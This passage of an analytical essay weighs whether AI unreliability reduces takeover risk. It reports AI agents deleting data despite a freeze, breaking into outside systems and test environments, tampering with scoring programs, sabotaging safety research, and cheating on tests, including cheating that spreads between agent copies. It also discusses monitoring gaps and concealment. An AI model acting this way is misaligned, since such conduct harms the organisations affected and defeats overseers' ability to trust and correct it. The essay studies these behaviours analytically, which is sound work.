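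The interviews show that teams tightly restrict their agents. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, first looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then looks for risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates faults in live systems but has only read access, so it writes reports and leaves the repairs to engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sealed test environment with strict checks on the agent's output.

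Rules like these would have made Replit's agent much less dangerous. With read-only access to the live database, it could not have deleted any records, even if it ignored Lemkin's freeze.

These figures are rough. With 60 answers, sampling error alone makes the 68% uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The survey reached people through the researchers' networks and events, and the interviews covered teams that had managed to deploy an agent, so careless companies and failed projects may be missing. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates. They collected the data between April and November 2025, which is old for this technology. Nearly a third of the agents also took more than ten steps alone.

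Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader version of the same answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as setting insurance prices or assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Regulators add to the delay, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices.

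Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why practice doesn't quickly solve the problem. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing itself for a few hours, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have to practice on public roads, where mistakes can kill people, so the process took more than two decades. They predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

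"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's sepsis model as its main example of how hard it is to catch faults in testing. The model does show this, but it is an awkward example for the paper because hundreds of hospitals, which are among the most safety-conscious institutions, had adopted it. Caution slowed the spread of AI in medicine but didn't keep out a system that didn't work well.

### Whether the limits held in 2026

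The limits on agents seem to have held in some regulated businesses. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports how Zafin, which makes software for banks, used its own agent system to change its code. On average, a request took 7.8 rounds of work and people stepped in 2.9 times, or about once every 2.7 rounds. Zafin has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much help its own product needs.

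AI companies give their own agents much more freedom. OpenAI's agents, for example, now finish about a third of its researchers' half-day tasks without anyone stepping in, and such tasks almost certainly take more than ten steps. Nobody has repeated the survey by Pan and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether ordinary companies have also given their agents more freedom.

Companies limit agents because agents make mistakes, so they will probably loosen the limits as agents make fewer. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and a person checks its work every ten steps. The chance of at least one error between checks is about 10%. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the company switches to checking every hundred steps, the chance is still about 10%, but the agent will typically have built on the error for ten times as many steps before anyone checks. Pan and colleagues think that human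 checks may last as a deliberate design principle. That would require companies to keep paying for checks that find fewer and fewer errors.

The incidents of 2026 expose a larger gap in the engineers' answer. In the Medicare break-in and the Anthropic cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, mostly in training or tests, and sometimes with safeguards off. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's risks as arising mainly from deployment, not development. Slow adoption by hospitals couldn't have protected Services Australia, because the agent that broke in wasn't a product any customer had adopted.

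Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case in its recent internal tests where a model broke out of a properly running test environment. The company did find that models had used gaps in environments that staff had configured wrongly. Ordinary software often has the same problem, where a sound security measure fails because someone set it up incorrectly. A limit on an agent is therefore only as reliable as the people and programs that maintain it.

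### Accidents as warnings

Small accidents could make a catastrophe less likely if people learn from them in time, as they sometimes do. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and many people think automated trading contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

The agent incidents have led to changes. Replit separated its databases. The UK institute stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for models probing or escaping a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. After the October cases, it also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation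 in 2027.

Researchers can also study accidents. Anthropic edited the transcript of one break-in to make it clearer that the model, Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so a simple misunderstanding about what was real could not explain the break-in.

A warning is useful only once somebody has noticed it, however, and that took a long time in 2026.

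| Incident | Time until the developer knew | Time until the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare break-in | Up to 54 days | 84 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 81 days |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | About seven months | At most about eight months |

In each case, the developer learned of the accident by searching old records, not from an alarm at the time. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January break-in by the early Opus 4.6. The company came across it in August while collecting material for METR.

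How much such delays matter depends on how often disasters would happen without a fix. If disasters of some kind would strike at random b times a year on average, and people need L years after the first small accident to find it and fix the cause, the chance of a disaster in the meantime is:

1 − exp(−b × L)

With one disaster every ten years, the risk of a disaster during a delay of 84 days is about 2%, and during a delay of a year about 10%. With one disaster a year, the risks are about 21% and 63%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one. But the disaster rate would probably rise as agents become more capable and gain access to more systems, so a delay that is tolerable now might not be in a few years. The agents also change during the delay. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that agents can complete grows by about 70% in 84 days, so any lesson learned by then is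 about outdated agents.

Some failures also give more warning than others. When an agent deletes data by mistake, the victim usually notices. As developers fix such blunders, agents will look safer and people will trust them with more. Skilled trespass is harder to notice. Services Australia didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI told it, and OpenAI found out only because the agent had left a full record of what it did. An agent that concealed its actions, or behaved well until it had enough access to do great harm, might cause no small accidents for anyone to learn from.

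## Whether goals are as brittle as skills

Training shapes both a system's abilities and what it uses them for, and either could break when conditions change. The engineers consider only a loss of ability when they argue that an AI becomes clumsy in unfamiliar situations and that a clumsy AI can't take over the world. If a system stays skilled on new inputs but stops behaving well, its brittleness is part of the danger.

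### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

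Getting the coin and running to the right had always earned the same reward, so the agent could score perfectly by learning either, and running right was apparently easier to learn. The skin cancer model that relied on ink marks had a similar fault, but it only gave a wrong answer, whereas the CoinRun agent took a long series of effective actions towards the wrong place.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions and the path τ that it takes satisfies, on average:

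p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take that path, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability that a program with no goal would take it. An agent that clears every obstacle on its way to the wrong end of the level meets the condition, but one stuck against a wall doesn't.

In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent, which had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

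An ordinary success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent with the standard training got the coin in about 59% of attempts in the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it on the way. An engineer who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was bad at fetching coins and miss that it was mostly good at something else.

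The fault was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level enabled the agent to find it anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish, and nobody can list all the goals that a general-purpose agent might confuse.

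A small network trained on only one game also has no information about what its designers want, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it learns human faces, which image generators almost never draw without a nose. She adds that the match needn't be exact, since people's values also differ from one another's. This reason to doubt a catastrophe would still hold if AI became perfectly reliable. She makes one important exception, for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share people's values. A model may also learn what people value and still not act on it.

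### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training on a narrow subject can change a language model's behaviour on many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about a fifth of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring them out.

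Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared almost entirely when the users in the training data said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. Later in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also tried to sabotage safety research in other tests. Most of this wider misbehaviour went away when the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable there. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

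These results are stronger evidence than CoinRun because they come from general-purpose models that had plenty of information about what people consider harmful. They suggest that flawed training on one subject can make a model behave badly on very different ones. But Betley's model still gave acceptable answers most of the time, even to questions chosen to elicit bad ones. It is disturbing that a model would recommend enslaving humanity, but one that does so in one answer and gives sensible advice in the next isn't carrying out a plan.

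### Consistent and scattered errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models fail. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, had proposed in 2023 that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, and that a superhuman AI might therefore be a "hot mess" instead of single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal.

The team gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

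Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The team's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more scattered their errors were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

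The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the data were noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at identifying the right target faster than they got better at reaching it consistently.

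A takeover requires many actions that serve the same end. Scattered errors don't, and they often undo one another, so the harm they cause is more like an industrial accident. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If their finding about length holds for future systems, it is good experimental support for the engineers, because misbehaviour would be least organised in the longest plans.

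Critics doubt that the measure supports this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails.

The team's programming tasks show the same problem. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular check with probability p. Its error is then 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives:

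Incoherence = p

An agent whose pass rate on that check rises from 10% to 90% therefore goes from 10% incoherent to 90% incoherent. The relationship is less simple over many checks, but a high incoherence score can still mean only that failures are rare.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly end at more answers than a short one, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models.

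One of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post. He apologised for a sloppy summary on the team's blog, which he said they had revised, but defended the paper itself. He wrote that the measure describes what failures look like, not how common they are, and that a model whose failures vary is safer because any unwanted goal is less likely to be consistent across copies or over time.

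That is reasonable for a single plan, where one large error can ruin the rest. It is less reassuring when many small actions add up. Suppose a million copies of a model each take one action, with a shared bias of 0.01 in some direction and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their incoherence is 99.99%. But the bias adds up to 10,000, while the random errors mostly cancel and typically total about 1,000. The bias would largely determine the outcome, as it might if the copies were screening job applicants.

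Another commenter pointed out that Google is less coherent but far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees. An organisation can waste a lot of effort on internal conflict and still easily defeat a smaller, more focused rival.

As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, a further limit is that better learning doesn't remove the part of a model's bias that comes from designers rewarding the wrong thing. The part that comes from failing to learn what training rewarded should shrink as models improve, so the team worries that bias from the reward itself would come to dominate wherever the reward is badly chosen. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

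### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
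| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test is small, with five repeats of each scenario. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could easily change, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Anthropic's and Google's newer models also cheat much less than some of their earlier ones, which suggests that developers can make models avoid cheating more reliably.

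Some of what Gray Swan counts could be carelessness. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the program that scores the work, which is harder to do by accident.

An average rate doesn't show how consistent the cheating is. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, the first model's incoherence is zero and the second's is 96%, even if every cheat is equally skilful.

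Misunderstanding may explain some cheating. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model it checked tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

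Clearer rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. A detailed list of forbidden actions, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Engineers can fairly take this as evidence that some test scores exaggerate what models can do.

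### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish properly.

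When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. In every network he planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Checks that rely on several copies of a model would be much weaker if the copies behaved like this, because one copy's misconduct could make the others more likely to misbehave.

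This cheating is hard to attribute to incompetence. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code to get past the faulty test. The instructions stated the rule, and agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for breaking it. Some confusion about the test probably played a part, since adding a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% in the older GPT-4.1. But the same note cut it only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of Luna's cheating looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, getting the work accepted.

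The aim was narrow, however, and usually didn't last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. An aim that rarely lasts beyond one conversation can't support a plan that takes years, although Vaid leaves open whether cheats stored in a shared memory or in training data would have a more lasting effect.

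Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the same model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so its perfect record in one experiment didn't guarantee good behaviour in others. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments, so his percentages don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

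### Safe behaviour must be reliable too

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, stay within the limits of a task and report problems honestly, and they count on this behaviour as a safeguard. An engineer who doubts that an AI could take a million steps without a ruinous mistake should also doubt that it could keep to this training through a million conversations without a serious lapse.

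Even an agent with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, 0.8% per task, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent. Many ordinary tasks lack the opportunities to cheat that Gray Swan's scenarios offer, but companies give agents far more than 100 tasks.

The essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that society should require more reliability from AI than from any earlier technology. A safety method that works in most situations isn't enough, because AI will eventually encounter the others too. This standard is too strict if it means that every lapse could be fatal, since cheating on a programming test usually does no lasting harm. One reader replied that the useful question is which behaviours need near-perfect reliability.

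Another reader compared the problem to a nuclear reactor. Engineers give a reactor several cooling systems, but some also plan for all of them to fail by shaping the floor underneath so that molten fuel separates into safer amounts. The equivalent for AI would be a safeguard that works even when the model is unreliable or misbehaves, such as keeping records of every large computing centre and being able to disconnect each one. People would still have to maintain this safeguard.

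A deliberate takeover would require both a lapse in good behaviour and enough skill to exploit it. Unreliability makes the lapse more likely but success less likely. Risk can therefore rise even as behaviour improves, if skill improves faster. As an invented example, suppose developers cut the chance of a serious lapse from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while the chance that an AI could then succeed rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The overall risk would be a hundred times higher.

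## What daily engineering work reveals about the risk and what it hides

Engineers who run machine learning systems see failures of skill and behaviour firsthand, so their low estimates of risk deserve more attention than an outsider's guess. But an engineer can know a current system extremely well and still know little about its successors.

### What engineers see that others miss

Most people learn about AI from demonstrations and benchmark scores, and companies choose many of the ones they see. Engineers also see the ordinary results. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, for example, got attention for the problems on which its model made progress, but someone watching the whole run would mostly have seen the model fail.

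Engineers also know how failures get past tests. Nurses at Michigan's hospital complained about the sepsis alerts, and Claude's users complained about bad answers while Anthropic's tests were missing the decline. Engineers who have been through a few episodes like these have good reason to distrust high test scores.

Engineers' daily experience is strong evidence for premise 1, that deployed systems fail often and in unexpected ways. It gives much less direct evidence about premise 2, because few engineers have watched an AI attempt anything like a long hostile plan.

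### Weaker models and more visible failures

Many engineers don't work with the best models. A company that answers millions of customer requests pays for each one, so it may well choose a small, cheap model. Other engineers maintain old or narrow systems, such as the decades-old statistical methods that Narayanan and Kapoor found are still used to make decisions about people. Some models from late 2026 still do very badly at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, while the best do very well, so engineers who use only the weaker models will form a very different idea of what AI can do from those who use only the best.

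Engineers also spend more time on failures than on successes, because people call them when something fails. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) shows how this can mislead. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose to about 1.8 times its earlier level per developer, while the number that undid earlier changes rose only to 1.4 times its earlier level.

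Suppose a developer used to make 100 changes, and colleagues later had to undo 5 of them. At the rates in the study, the developer now makes 180 changes and colleagues undo 7. The failure rate has fallen from 5% to 3.9%, but whoever cleans up the bad changes has 40% more work and could easily conclude that the code is getting worse. The failure rate is the better guide to whether AI can act accurately over a long plan, while the number of failures matters more for the accumulating small harms that worry Carlini.

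The count of undone changes includes only faults that somebody noticed. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Late in the study, the company also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. Some faults may therefore still be in the code. He et al. still consider undone changes better evidence than review comments, because careless review that let in more bad code should eventually lead to more repairs.

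Working with AI every day can also make it look better than it is. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A programmer whose activity nearly tripled would feel that the job had been transformed, though customers might hardly notice a difference.

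The likely reason is that writing code is only one part of releasing software. People also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it. This supports the engineers' suspicion that skill at separate tasks leads to practical results quite slowly. But some of the delay comes from human organisations, and that part would do less to slow a criminal looking for a security hole, who doesn't need a product manager's approval.

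### The present and the trend

Engineers' experience is mostly of today's systems, while the strong conclusion is about the coming decades. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the first should affect an estimate of the second:

odds after = odds before × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

Suppose an engineer starts with a 10% estimate that AI will become reliable enough for a takeover within 20 years, then sees AI systems fail frequently in 2026. Such failures are almost certain if AI is going to stay unreliable, but they are also very likely if AI is going to become reliable in the 2030s. If the two probabilities are 1 and 0.9, the engineer's estimate falls only to 9.1%.

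A record of the same failures over time is stronger evidence. An engineer might try the same awkward cases on every new model for five years and see no improvement. If that result is three times as likely when AI is going to stay unreliable, the risk estimate should fall from 10% to 3.6%. If the failures have disappeared instead, the estimate should rise. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a thousand bug reports from one year can be weaker evidence than a few dozen test cases reused for years. METR's trend also tracks performance over time, and it shows rapid improvement, at least on tasks that a program can check.

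People with great expertise have inferred too much from the AI systems of their time. After a program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Alan Bundy, a highly cited AI researcher, argued that the threat came from machines that are "too dumb", and that these endanger individuals but not humanity. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* reprints his argument. Bundy pointed out that the best chess program could only play chess and the best self-driving car could only drive. He didn't expect this to change soon, having "lived through too many AI hype cycles".

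Bundy described those systems correctly. But one language model can now write software, prove theorems and learn an unfamiliar game, so his main evidence that AI would stay narrow is out of date. Scott Fahlman, another researcher MacDonald quotes, thought AI could not decide to take over within "the next couple of decades", partly because recent advances were in recognising patterns rather than in planning. That reason is also out of date. His other reason, that AI systems won't develop a desire to dominate, could still be right, and it doesn't depend on whether they are reliable.

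Remembering past hype is still useful, because many confident predictions about AI failed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, explains that academics learned from the "AI winters", when overpromising had given the field a bad reputation, to prefer rigorous results today to predictions about tomorrow. The paper adds that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't be able to do soon.

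Estimates of risk depend heavily on how fast people expect AI to progress. In forecasts from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that experts thought an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of 10% of the world's population, was about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. So an engineer and a worried researcher could agree about how unreliable today's systems are and still give very different estimates of risk because they expect different rates of progress.

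### People inside the frontier companies

Staff at the leading AI companies also work with machine learning systems every day and see them fail, yet some are very alarmed. Besides Hubinger at Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

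This may be because they have seen stronger models. OpenAI's mathematics results came from a model it hadn't released, so engineers elsewhere could not try it. This gap in access may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and asked whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release and six gave more mixed answers.

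The researchers who expected secrecy mostly reasoned that selling access would help competitors or take computing power that a company could use for its own research. One of them expected companies to sell cheaper models trained to imitate the strongest ones. A start-up founder disagreed, because companies need revenue to satisfy investors and holding a model back is expensive.

Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Seven of them came from searches for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came through recommendations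 and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. So it is not very surprising that 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

Hubinger leads research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, a job that probably attracts people who are already worried. That explains less about Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining (the work of building the models), or about the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. The signatories describe "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and ask the American government to help develop ways of slowing it down. But they are self-selected, and the statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sincerely sign it.

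Warnings from AI companies are harder to assess because a company may benefit when people think its product is powerful enough to be frightening. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't believe it was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often toned it down for the press. He left his job, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his forecast could still be wrong.

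Other engineers have incentives too. Someone who sells an AI product wants customers to think it is under control, and someone whose employer insists on AI may enjoy pointing out its mistakes. Academics risk their reputations by making dramatic predictions that fail. These incentives are a reason to examine everyone's arguments carefully, but we can't tell from them whose estimate is too high or too low.

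Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that percentages like Hubinger's sound scientific but aren't backed by data. She is right that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The same objection applies to an engineer who puts the risk at one in a thousand.

### What the surveys measured

A survey could test whether running deployed systems makes people less worried about catastrophe by asking people who do this work and people who don't the same question. The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't make that comparison.

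The research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in October 2023 and published it the following year. It contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In one question, reproduced in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. The question covers extinction and permanent loss of control, but leaves out mass deaths from which humanity would recover. It also sets no time limit, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

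About 20,000 people received the survey and 2,778 answered, or roughly 14%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Mitchell, a researcher who ignored her invitation, suggested that the people who answered were probably more junior. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is. The answers are also three years old and predate agents that can do hours of work.

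In 2024, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not the main answer. The website Intelligibberish turned this into the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That misreads the question, because someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

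The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey, which Brookings cited as a reason to expect slow progress, is closer to premise 3. But according to TechSpot, the question was whether adding computing power and data to current models would produce general intelligence, and a researcher could answer "unlikely" while expecting a new method to succeed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That preference about pace could reflect concerns about jobs or misuse as well as catastrophe.

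The nearest thing to the right comparison is in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 answered, a response rate of 10%. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are some of the average ratings:

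| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

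People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks overstated, as the engineers' argument would predict. But they were also slightly less inclined to dismiss AGI as too distant or to trust the off switch. The industry group was also tiny, with averages consistent with 14 people, while the academics' averages fit a group of about 55. At those sizes, the 0.30 gap on whether the risks are overstated has a standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be chance.

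The safety researchers' answers differ by far more, but most of these researchers came from a single fellowship for people interested in AI safety. The "industry" category also included researchers who may never have run a deployed system, and none of the survey's nine statements mentioned reliability.

Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, or knew only the name. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts, so each side could accuse the other of not knowing the subject. It's also unclear whether knowing about safety research makes people worried, since people who are already worried have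 more reason to read about it.

A better study would ask people to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe before they started running deployed systems and again a few years later, and would record which models they used. It would also need a comparison group, because everyone's views may change as AI improves. Without such a study, the claim that deployment experience lowers these estimates remains untested.
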